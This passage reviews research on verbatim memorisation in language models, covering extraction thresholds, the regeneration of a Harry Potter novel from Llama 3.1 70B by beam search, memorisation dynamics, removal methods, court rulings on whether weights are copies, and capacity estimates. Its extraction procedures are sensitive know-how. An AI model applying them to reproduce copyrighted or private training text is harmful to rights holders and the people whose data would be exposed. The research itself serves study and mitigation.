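Because p is the product of fifty probabilities, it can be small even when each one is high. If the model gives each token of the suffix a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the exact suffix appears about once in 200 attempts. A common threshold for counting a suffix as extracted is 0.1%, or once in a thousand attempts, which still requires an average of about 87% per token. In the units of the training loss, this threshold corresponds to 10 bits for the whole suffix. The 150 bits assumed earlier for a 50-token passage that the model has never seen correspond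 to a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁵.

Exact matching can still miss a passage that the model has largely memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given one prefix from the novel, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix. The greedy test missed it because a slightly different version was more likely, at 14.8%. These two versions and a third near match had a combined probability of about 36%. On Wikipedia passages, allowing small differences raised the share that the open model OLMo 2 32B could reproduce from 1.42% to 2.57%.

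### Size, repetition and prefix length

In the first large extraction study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from the largest version of GPT-2, with either no prompt or a few tokens of web text. They picked out 1,800 suspicious samples and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed 604 different pieces of memorised training text among them.

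They also found that a slight change to the prompt could make a large difference. After "3.14159", greedy decoding gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly, and after "pi is 3.14159", it gave 799. The added words contain no digits, so they only made it clearer which sequence the prompt belonged to. Longer context also helped with 273 passages the researchers had found by prompting GPT-2 with five to ten tokens of web text. GPT-2 didn't reliably reproduce any of them when given the same short prompt again, but it did so for nearly all when given the full preceding text.

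Repetition and model size mattered too. One page in GPT-2's training data listed links to Reddit discussions, some many times. The researchers prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the part all the links shared, and drew 10,000 continuations from each. The largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times. The medium one produced about half of those, and the smallest produced none.

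In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested the GPT-Neo family, four open models with between 125 million and 6 billion weights. They gave each model a prefix from its training data, the Pile, and checked whether it produced the 50 tokens that followed. The share of passages extracted rose roughly log-linearly with model size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the prefix. This means that each doubling of one of these factors added about the same number of percentage points.

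- A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the suffixes.
- The largest model reproduced 33% of the suffixes after 50 tokens of prefix and 65% after 450, or about ten points more for each doubling.
- Passages that occurred only a few times rarely came out. Among passages with 100 copies, the model with 2.7 billion weights reproduced 53.6% after 150 tokens of prefix.

These percentages are high because the researchers included many heavily repeated passages. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model reproduced only 7% of the suffixes, even with 950 tokens of prefix.

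Larger models are also better at guessing, but that doesn't explain the trend. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the suffixes, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones.

The exact slopes don't carry over to other models. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that overlapped with the Pile, but their developers had removed duplicates. The version with 66 billion weights reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. More copies don't always lead to better recall either. T5, which fills gaps in text, did better on passages with 138 to 158 copies than on those with 159 to 196, because the passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space.

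### Whole books

An average over random passages is a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured memorisation of 200 individual books in 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random, and the other half included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

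They moved a window along each book, ten characters at a time. Each window held a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix, and the researchers calculated p for every suffix. *The Great Gatsby* alone has about 27,000 windows. They overlap because nobody outside the companies knows where the training process cut the text into pieces. The result for a book is its coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one suffix with p above the threshold / all characters in the book

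Most models reproduced very little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, had coverage below 2% for most of the 200 books at the usual threshold of 0.1%. But its coverage was about 96% for the first Harry Potter book and also nearly complete for George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how coverage falls at stricter thresholds, with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* for comparison.

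| Book and model | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Harry Potter, Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Harry Potter, Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three of these models trained on Books3, so training on a book is not enough for a model to memorise it. Size explains part of the difference, but the two Llama models are almost the same size. The heavily memorised books were mostly famous ones, which people quote and copy across the web. Seven large models from four companies had memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain widely quoted lines.

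A longer prefix brought out more of some books. For *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. Any single figure for how much of a book a model has memorised therefore depends partly on the prompts used. But in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the same long stretches did not appear at any prefix length tested, from 25 to 800 tokens.

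Even when coverage is high, someone without the book might not be able to get it out of the model, because extracting it in 50-token pieces would take about half the book in prompts. So the researchers also tried to regenerate Harry Potter with Llama 3.1 70B from a single opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, following eight continuations at once and keeping those that were most probable as a whole. The program generated 50 tokens at a time and added them to the prompt, dropping the oldest text once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt contained nothing that the researchers had copied from the story. They intervened only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to predict the end of the document, by having the program insert the next heading, such as "CHAPTER THREE".

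The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Compared word by word with the original, it scored 0.992, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, and the model very occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

Chiang's claim that a language model can't quote exactly is wrong for some books. The New York Times claimed that GPT-4 recites text after only "minimal prompting". Cooper and colleagues didn't test GPT-4, but one open model can recite text this way. OpenAI's description of memorisation as rare fits the average better, since Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. Cooper and colleagues call Harry Potter an extreme case and found that neither side's account in the copyright lawsuits fits the measurements.

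### Ruling out chance

Each book has tens of thousands of windows, so a skilled model might complete a few suffixes by luck. Cooper and colleagues checked for this by testing a model that hadn't seen the books and by testing the models on books they couldn't have seen.

The training data for Microsoft's Phi 4 didn't include whole copyrighted books. Given prefixes of up to 800 tokens from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the model reached the 0.1% threshold in only four small areas of the book. These contained famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention, which were very probably in its training data from other sources.

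For the other check, they ran Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended, including Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no suffix came near the threshold at any prefix length. With prefixes of 200 tokens or more, the most probable of about 62,000 suffixes had a p below 10⁻¹⁵.

The easiest suffix in the new novel took about 50 bits to encode, while any suffix that counts as extracted takes at most 10. The 40-bit difference must come from information specific to the older books, which the weights hold in some form, since the model had a prefix and a general command of English for the new novel too. The comparison also shows that an 800-token prefix doesn't by itself make the next lines of a novel predictable, so the longer prefixes that brought out most of *Beloved* were retrieving memorised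 text.

### Other text before the prefix

These tests put nothing before the prefix, but many applications place instructions or search results in the prompt. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested whether such text suppresses recitation. They took prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens from 50,000 random passages in the Pile's web pages. They tested each prefix by itself, with the most closely related document from a collection of about 68,000 before it, and with the least related document before it. They used the assistant versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B, without the usual chat formatting.

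They counted a suffix as extractable if p was above about one in nine million. This is far looser than the 0.1% threshold, and their suffixes had only 32 tokens, so the counts aren't comparable with those for books. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B, and the last two columns are derived from the overlaps that Satvaty and colleagues report.

| Prefix | Extractable alone | Extractable after a related document | Lost | Gained |
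|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| 64 tokens | 384 | 387 | 23 | 26 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 24 | 37 |

The length of the prefix mattered far more than the added document. Most passages that were extractable without the document stayed extractable with it, and this group grew with longer prefixes. The other two models showed the same pattern. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses more passages than it brings out, but for this model and related documents, that was true only with the shortest prefix.

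Most of the passages that changed status were close to the threshold, where a small shift in p is enough. One exception was a page that began as a personal advertisement and then switched to boilerplate about local businesses from a telephone directory, starting "These factors are similar to those you might use". Given the prefix alone, the model assigned the true continuation a probability of about 6%. When a question about plotting the results of a factor analysis was placed before the prefix, the probability fell to about 3 × 10⁻²².

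Adding text before the prefix could also help. In one case, it raised the chance that Llama would correctly continue Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" from about one in 1.7 billion to one in 6,700. The added text included a question about what to call someone who loves silence, and the poem's second line also mentions silence. That overlap may have helped, though a single case can't show that it did.

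### When the prompt supplies the passage

Some of the gains in the study by Satvaty and colleagues have nothing to do with memorisation. In one case, the prefix came from a forum post about a computer game, and the post had started to repeat itself, so the suffix was already in the prompt. In another, the prefix was a numbered list of objects from a PDF file, and the model only had to continue the numbering. The study didn't run the same test on text that the models had never seen, so its counts include copying and pattern-following as well as recitation.

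A prompt can therefore bring out a passage either by identifying text that the model has memorised, as "pi is" did, or by containing the passage or enough of it to work out the rest. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose telling these apart by running the same procedure on similar text written after the training cutoff. If the procedure brings out this unseen text just as often, its success on the training text doesn't show memorisation.

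In their simplest example, they ask a model to repeat a passage word for word. OLMo 2 32B did so for 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages it had never seen. A less obvious example uses a method that searches for a strange string of tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Llama 2 13B passed this test with the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The string for Brunson's remark contained "allowed", "worst", "think" and "possible scenario", all of which are in the remark.

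The length of the suffix a model must complete matters as much as the length of the prefix, because a few tokens are easy to guess. In one experiment, OLMo 2 received 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from 5,000 written later. With 10-token suffixes, it completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the training passages it completed. With 50-token suffixes, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the later ones.

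The same comparison can set a threshold for books in place of the fixed 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues set one for Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* by running Llama 3.1 70B on his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They removed quotations from older works and took the highest remaining suffix probability, about 10⁻²¹ or 38% per token, as the threshold for memorisation. They found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay above it. But a suffix at the threshold would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted with the same confidence within 100,000 attempts. The researchers therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes both the comparison and a realistic limit on attempts.

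The 68.5% figure may include text that the model hasn't memorised word for word. Llama could have learned the older novel's plot and characters from reviews and summaries, which would make its names and events easier to predict than those of a new book, so comparing the two novels can't fully separate this knowledge from memory of the wording. Knowing the plot and characters is less likely to explain suffixes far above the threshold, and 55.6% of the book still counts as memorised when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

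## Do the weights contain a copy of the memorised text?

Llama 3.1 70B can regenerate nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from six tokens, so its weights must contain most of what distinguishes the book from other English prose. It is less clear that they contain the text itself, because nobody can point to the weights that hold a given page, and a model partly rebuilds a memorised passage from its general ability with language. Researchers have studied what form memorised passages take in the weights, when they enter and whether they can be removed. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave opposite answers on whether what the weights hold counts as a copy.

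### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can complete a passage from its training text without having stored it. Prashanth and colleagues (2024) therefore sorted the passages that Pythia models can complete according to how the models might be doing it. A passage counted if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced exactly the next 32. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, set out the three kinds:

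- Recitation: the training text contains the passage more than five times. A common software licence would be a typical case.
- Reconstruction: the passage follows a pattern that the model can continue, such as a numbered list or a line that keeps repeating.
- Recollection: the passage is rare and doesn't follow such a pattern.

A model can reconstruct a passage that follows a predictable pattern without having stored it, so reconstruction is not evidence that the weights contain the passage. Recitation, the reproduction of text that appears many times in the training data, is expected if training compresses the data, because storing a passage saves bits each time it recurs. Recollection, the reproduction of text that appears only once or twice, is harder to explain, because storing such a passage takes about as many bits as it saves.

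Dentan and colleagues doubt that recollection is a separate phenomenon. They examined attention weights, which record how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. For a 64-token passage, every attention head produces a 64-by-64 grid of these weights. If the three kinds of memorisation worked differently, their grids should look different. The researchers trained image-recognition networks to sort the grids into the three kinds, plus a fourth class for passages the model couldn't complete. The networks did worst on recollection, scoring 64.7%, where 100% means no mistakes.

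A simpler division into three classes worked much better: passages the model can largely guess from the prefix, other memorised passages, and passages it can't complete. The lowest score for any of these classes was 89.0%. The best three-way division stayed well ahead of the best four-way one even after the researchers adjusted for three classes being easier to sort into than four. Splitting the memorised passages by their number of copies didn't help the networks.

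Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after a handful of exposures may be an illusion. Attention weights alone can't settle this, because they show which tokens a model attends to but not what its feed-forward layers add. But Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), who inserted passages into the training data of partly trained models, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. According to Dentan and colleagues, Huang's team found that most passages a model seemed to have memorised from a few exposures had near copies elsewhere in the training text or followed a less obvious template.

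### How much general language skill contributes

Huang and colleagues also proposed that when a model recites a passage, certain groups of tokens in the prefix act as triggers. The vectors at those positions in the lower layers encode some of the important tokens still to come, and the model fills in the rest using its general language ability. Reciting a paragraph depends on many triggers spread along its length, whereas the model may look up a single fact mainly at one position, such as the end of a person's name.

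The opening sentence of Harry Potter shows why this would save space in the weights. Anyone with good English can guess "much" after "thank you very", but nobody could guess that the Dursleys live in Privet Drive. The weights need information specific to the book to predict "Privet", but hardly any to predict "much".

A model that spread probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would need roughly 780 bits to encode a 50-token passage. General skill with English reduces this by about 630, to the 150 bits assumed earlier. The usual threshold for extraction is 10 bits, so information specific to the passage has to remove about 140 more. That is less than a fifth of the total reduction, but without it the model would have practically no chance of producing the passage.

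So a text can still be stored in the weights even if the model partly rebuilds it. A compressed file also leaves out whatever the unpacking program can work out, and people still say that the file contains the document. But a compressed file is separate from the program that unpacks it. In a language model, the same weights hold both the information specific to the text and the general skill used to rebuild it, and researchers can't cleanly separate the two.

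A model can sometimes complete a passage word for word through general skill alone. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren't Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model, found the passages it could complete word for word, deleted them from the training text and trained a new model from scratch. They found 76,648 such passages with a model of 304 million weights and 175,813 with one of 2.8 billion. The new models could still complete many of the deleted passages. A stricter filter, which also removed any text that shared a short run of tokens with a deleted passage, reduced the number they could complete, but not to zero. Most of the remaining passages were simple patterns and templates. For example, a model can continue "Part I | Part II | Part III" with "Part IV" without having seen that list.

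In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues got models to recite texts the models had never been shown intact. One target was a recent article about the sprinter Noah Lyles's Olympic debut. The researchers trained models further on garbled versions, with some words replaced by random tokens or the capitalisation changed, so that they shared few or no runs of tokens with the original. After about ten training steps, a model could complete the original sentence, because the garbled versions together contained enough information to reconstruct it. So a model can reproduce a text word for word even if no training document contains it, and searching the training data for matching strings won't always reveal what the model can recite.

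Neither experiment casts much doubt on the results for novels, since a page of Harry Potter doesn't follow a template and the tests on unseen novels ruled out guessing.

### When passages enter the weights

Passages that a model will eventually memorise stand out from others almost as soon as training starts. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed 128 passages through the training of several Pythia models, using copies that the developers had saved along the way. A quarter of the passages were recitation and a quarter were recollection. The rest were comparison passages that the finished model couldn't complete, although half of those were repeated as heavily as the recited ones. The researchers left out code and passages with repeating patterns.

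In the model with a billion weights, the loss on recited passages separated from the loss on the comparison passages by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, nearly double the figure for the others. Its score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off at around the same time. Gradient descent apparently starts learning particular passages before it finishes learning grammar, although the compression account suggests that grammar should take priority when space is limited.

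The early result for recollected passages is odd, because each occurs at most five times in the whole training text. If those occurrences are spread evenly, the model would have been trained on fewer than one in 25 of these passages by step 1,000. It can't have memorised the others by then, so they were probably easier to predict from the start, or had near copies that the count missed. This supports Dentan's doubts about recollection.

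Eichin and colleagues also examined why recited passages need so much repetition. They split the effect of each training update on a passage into three factors:

change in loss on the passage = −(sensitivity × size of update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment runs from 1, when the update moves the weights in the direction that most reduces that loss, to −1, when it moves them in the opposite direction. An alignment of zero means the update doesn't change the loss on the passage.

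At each saved copy, the researchers added a passage to a batch of training text and calculated what an update would do.

| Passages | Alignment with the passage's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from about step 256, and falling |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Around zero |
| Comparison | About 0.18 | Around zero |

Training on other text keeps damaging what the model has learned about a recited passage, and each new copy of the passage repairs the damage. Recollected passages don't need these repairs, seemingly because they are stored in a part of the weights that other text doesn't change. It could also be because they are more like ordinary text. The damage was weaker in larger models, which may help explain why they memorise more.

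These figures come from 32 passages of each kind and from simulated updates. Pythia's developers didn't save everything needed to repeat the original updates, so the researchers had to estimate one part of the calculation and leave out another. The broad contrast between recited and recollected passages appeared across model sizes.

### Where the passages are

Eichin and colleagues found the strongest signs of memorisation in the lower layers, especially in the feed-forward parts. They then looked for the weights that contributed most to memorising their sample and set them to zero. After they zeroed at most one weight in 5,000, the billion-weight model reproduced almost none of the passages, and its predictions for the comparison passages changed little. Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models with up to a billion weights, disabling a single attention head was enough.

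Eichin and colleagues describe this head as part of a mechanism that different memorised passages share, so we can't conclude that it contains all the passages. The model may have lost a component that it needs for reciting rather than the information about each passage, just as a record player with a broken needle can't play even intact records.

Dentan and colleagues point to other layers. They found that the lower layers mattered most for passages a model can guess, while recalled passages relied on attention between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers. The experiments on editing facts suggest caution here too, since an edit can work well in a layer that never held the original fact. The evidence suggests that information about a passage is spread over many weights, and that recitation also depends on components that many passages share.

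### Removing recitation

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed most recitation from the open model OLMo 2 7B while leaving its reasoning almost unharmed. This suggests that memorised passages are not thoroughly mixed with everything else in the weights, because removing them would otherwise have ruined the model.

Their method uses the curvature of the loss. A direction has high curvature if changing all the weights slightly along it makes the loss rise steeply, and it is flat if the loss hardly changes. A memorised passage depends on precise settings, so its own loss rises steeply in some directions, but these directions differ from passage to passage. When the researchers averaged over about 20 million tokens of training text, the directions that mattered to only a few passages looked almost flat, while those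 that many kinds of text rely on stayed steep. They could therefore target memorised text by removing the flat directions.

In practice, they rewrote a weight matrix W from a feed-forward layer as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each part detects one pattern, vⱼ, in the layer's input and adds another, uᵢ, to the layer's output, with strength Cᵢⱼ. The average curvature of a part is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly the text activates the input pattern and λᵢ measures how much the loss depends on the output pattern. In three layers, the researchers ranked the parts by this product, kept the top parts that together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. The ranking doesn't require a list of memorised passages, although they used one to choose which layers to edit.

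Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of passages from its training text, and afterwards it could recite 3.4%. For famous historical quotations, which the researchers had not used in developing the edit, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method that trains on examples of what the model should forget did about as well on the training passages, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on different tasks.

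| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

When recitation collapsed, scores on closed-book questions fell by only about a seventh to a quarter, so the model must recall most facts in some way other than reciting sentences from its training text. Factual recall still suffered more than logic, and the loss was worst for rare kinds of fact. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. This makes sense if the steepness of a direction reflects how much text relies on it. Facts that appear in thousands of documents would then be protected in the same way as grammar, while those that appear in only a few would be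 as exposed as memorised passages.

The damage to arithmetic was surprisingly specific. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether the model had memorised sums or whether calculation needs precise, rarely used directions in the weights.

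The gap between recitation and facts may look larger than it is, because a small drop in accuracy per token ruins a long recitation but not a two-token answer. Counting near matches raised the recitation scores only to 9% and 24%, which is slight evidence that the gap is real, since one wrong token can also make the tokens after it wrong. Stronger evidence comes from a measurement that doesn't depend on generating text. At one layer of the unedited model, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the steepest tenth 26% more strongly.

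The edit also made the model worse at predicting text in general, by about a quarter of a bit per token. The researchers checked only the most probable continuation, and a passage that no longer appears there could still have a probability far above chance. The edit may therefore have weakened the model's memory of some passages without erasing it.

### Training a model that doesn't recite

The developers of Apertus, an open model released in 2025 by a group of Swiss research institutions, tried instead to prevent recitation during training. They used the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss. The tokens just before a position determine whether it is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped each time an identical passage appears. However often the passage is repeated, the model is never trained to predict those tokens in that context. To recite the passage, it would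 have to predict them from what it learned elsewhere, and a wrong prediction is likely to make the text that follows diverge from the original.

In tests, Apertus did not recite passages that appeared up to 128 times in its training text. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights reproduced more than half of the passages that appeared 100 times in its training text. The models and tests differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that next-token prediction doesn't have to lead to recitation.

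Apertus's weights may still hold most of the information needed to rebuild a passage, with gaps that stop the model from doing so. The loss still counted most of the passage's tokens, and training raised the scores of those tokens each time. The method is less reliable when a text circulates in several slightly different versions, because different wording changes which tokens are skipped. The model can then learn a token from one version that was skipped in another.

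### Is the trained model a copy in law?

The legal question here is whether the finished weights are themselves a copy of the memorised text, even if nobody ever prompts the model. Separate questions arise when developers copy works to assemble training data and when a model reproduces them in its answers.

The Munich Regional Court has held in two cases that a model's weights contain a copy of memorised text. In one, GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Chambers' *The Historic Ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o stored the lyrics in their parameters, while OpenAI argued that the models reflect statistical patterns and don't store specific texts. The court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. According to the law firm Peterka & Partners,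 simple prompts produced nearly identical lyrics, which the court treated as evidence that the model had memorised them. It then held that this memorisation was a reproduction within the model, separate from any output. The decision is under appeal.

On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, over six compositions. Conventus Law reports that the court prohibited, among other acts, reproduction in Germany through memorisation in the model.

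In November 2025, England's High Court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. It found that the model had not stored Getty Images' photographs, according to Osler's *German and UK Courts Diverge on Whether AI Models Infringe Copyright*. The two courts considered different kinds of model and different evidence, so their findings about what the models contain could both be right.

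The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for EU law, but may not do so soon. Its first case on generative AI is a claim against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar discusses the trained model anyway, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024. The court's initial questions concerned storing ANI's articles for training and using them in answers, rather than whether the model is a copy.

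### A test based on effort

No US court has yet decided whether a model's weights contain a copy of the text it memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that US courts will apply a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work if and only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, even if a machine is needed to read it, so the unfamiliar format of the weights isn't decisive. How much the user has to supply matters more. Microsoft Word, for example, can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types it in.

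On this test, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*, which Lemley and Cooper couldn't extract. Works that take hundreds or thousands of attempts to extract are harder to classify. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the model already stored the one successful output, it is hard to deny that it also stored all the unsuccessful ones, which would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. They conclude that the model holds only the ingredients of such a work.

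That argument is weaker than it looks, because a memorised passage with a probability of one in a thousand is still far more probable than a typical alternative. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that it may be the most probable continuation, in which case a program that searches for the most probable text will find it at the first attempt. The effort needed therefore depends on the method of generating text as well as on the weights. An earlier article, *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), argues that the generation method affects how much memorised text comes out of a model but not how much is in it. A test based on effort could also turn an old model into an infringing copy when somebody invents a better extraction method. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will change as research advances.

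Other critics think the test finds too many copies. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which takes a separate step to produce a recognisable image. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system draws that picture, whereas the language model generates the text itself. The tests on unseen novels support their reply.

The legal scholar Oren Bracha objects that copyright protects expression and doesn't cover a physical encoding that nobody reads. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule like that, but doubt that it is current law, because American courts protect even unpublished letters. On their reading of the statute, a company that downloads Llama 3.1 70B makes a new copy of Harry Potter, and would need a legal defence for it even if no one ever asks the model about the book.

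## How much fits in a model and which facts are left out

Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of a few famous novels and almost nothing of many others it was trained on, partly because its capacity is limited. Researchers measure capacity in bits per parameter, the amount of information a model can store divided by its number of weights. But limited capacity alone doesn't explain which facts a model lacks, because most of the missing facts would fit.

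### Measuring capacity

Ordinary web text can't be used to measure capacity because nobody knows how many bits of fact it contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li again used invented people. A program chose each person's details at random, which makes the information in them easy to calculate. For example, there are 67,200 possible birth dates, so specifying one takes about 16 bits. A person's birth date, home town, university, subject, employer and pronoun take 47.6 bits in total.

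They trained models with up to half a billion weights on biographies in many different wordings, then calculated:

bits per parameter = (bits needed to list the facts from scratch − bits still needed with the model's help) / number of weights

The bits still needed are the model's loss on names and details, leaving out stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from". When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models reached about 2 bits per parameter whatever their shape, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, about 260 million parameters would be enough to store the facts about ten million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

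Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can store by training them on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the researchers added strings, the total that a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could hold the equivalent of about 36,000 strings.

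Real text is harder to measure, because a model can predict much of a passage from its general command of the language. Morris and colleagues use the term unintended memorisation for what the model has stored about the particular passage beyond that:

unintended memorisation = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with the better of the two models

The two models are the one being tested and a reference model, often a larger one trained on much more text. If encoding a passage takes 150 bits with the reference model and 10 with the tested model, the unintended memorisation is 140 bits. Giving the value of 2¹⁰⁰ doesn't count as unintended memorisation if the reference model can work it out too. By the same rule, a fact that both models have learned counts as general knowledge, so unintended memorisation doesn't measure stored facts.

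A third experiment gave a much lower capacity. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers to match short inputs with random labels.

| Experiment | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appear 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts that appear 100 times | 1 |
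| Song and Ye | One random label for each input | 0.8 |

Differences in what the researchers counted probably explain part of the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn how to write the sentences around the facts, which did not count towards their measured capacity, whereas Morris and colleagues counted every token of their random strings. Training time may matter too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 strings at a time, so a model with 36,000 strings to learn would have been trained on each one more than 50,000 times. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each difference contributes, so a range of roughly one to four bits is safer than any single figure.

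Capacity doesn't seem to depend much on which parts of the network are available. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every feed-forward layer, models still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times, so attention can evidently store facts without those layers. For facts that appeared 100 times, however, removing the layers clearly reduced capacity.

### Fifteen trillion tokens in 70 billion weights

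Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and its developers train it on 15 trillion tokens. At the highest of the usual estimates, 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity is:

70 billion × 3.6 = 252 billion bits

252 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens = 0.017 bits per token

At the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for unfamiliar text, storing all the training text would take 45 trillion bits. The model has room for about 0.6% of that, even if its weights were used for nothing else. Split equally, that room would give each 50-token passage less than one bit. Storing a passage takes about 150 bits, so the average passage can't be in the weights.

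But training doesn't give every passage an equal share of the model's capacity. A novel of 100,000 tokens would take around 300,000 bits, or about a millionth of that capacity, and a thousand such novels would take little more than 0.1 per cent. We can therefore tell from a model's size that it can't contain a copy of all its training text, but not whether it contains a particular book that is often quoted on the web.

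Morris and colleagues studied how small models memorise the average passage by training them on web text with all duplicates removed. The models memorised small collections completely. Once a collection exceeded a model's capacity, unintended memorisation fell and the model began to predict new text better. With the largest collections, models completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen, so general skill could explain every success. Ordinary training text, unlike the text in this experiment, contains many repeats.

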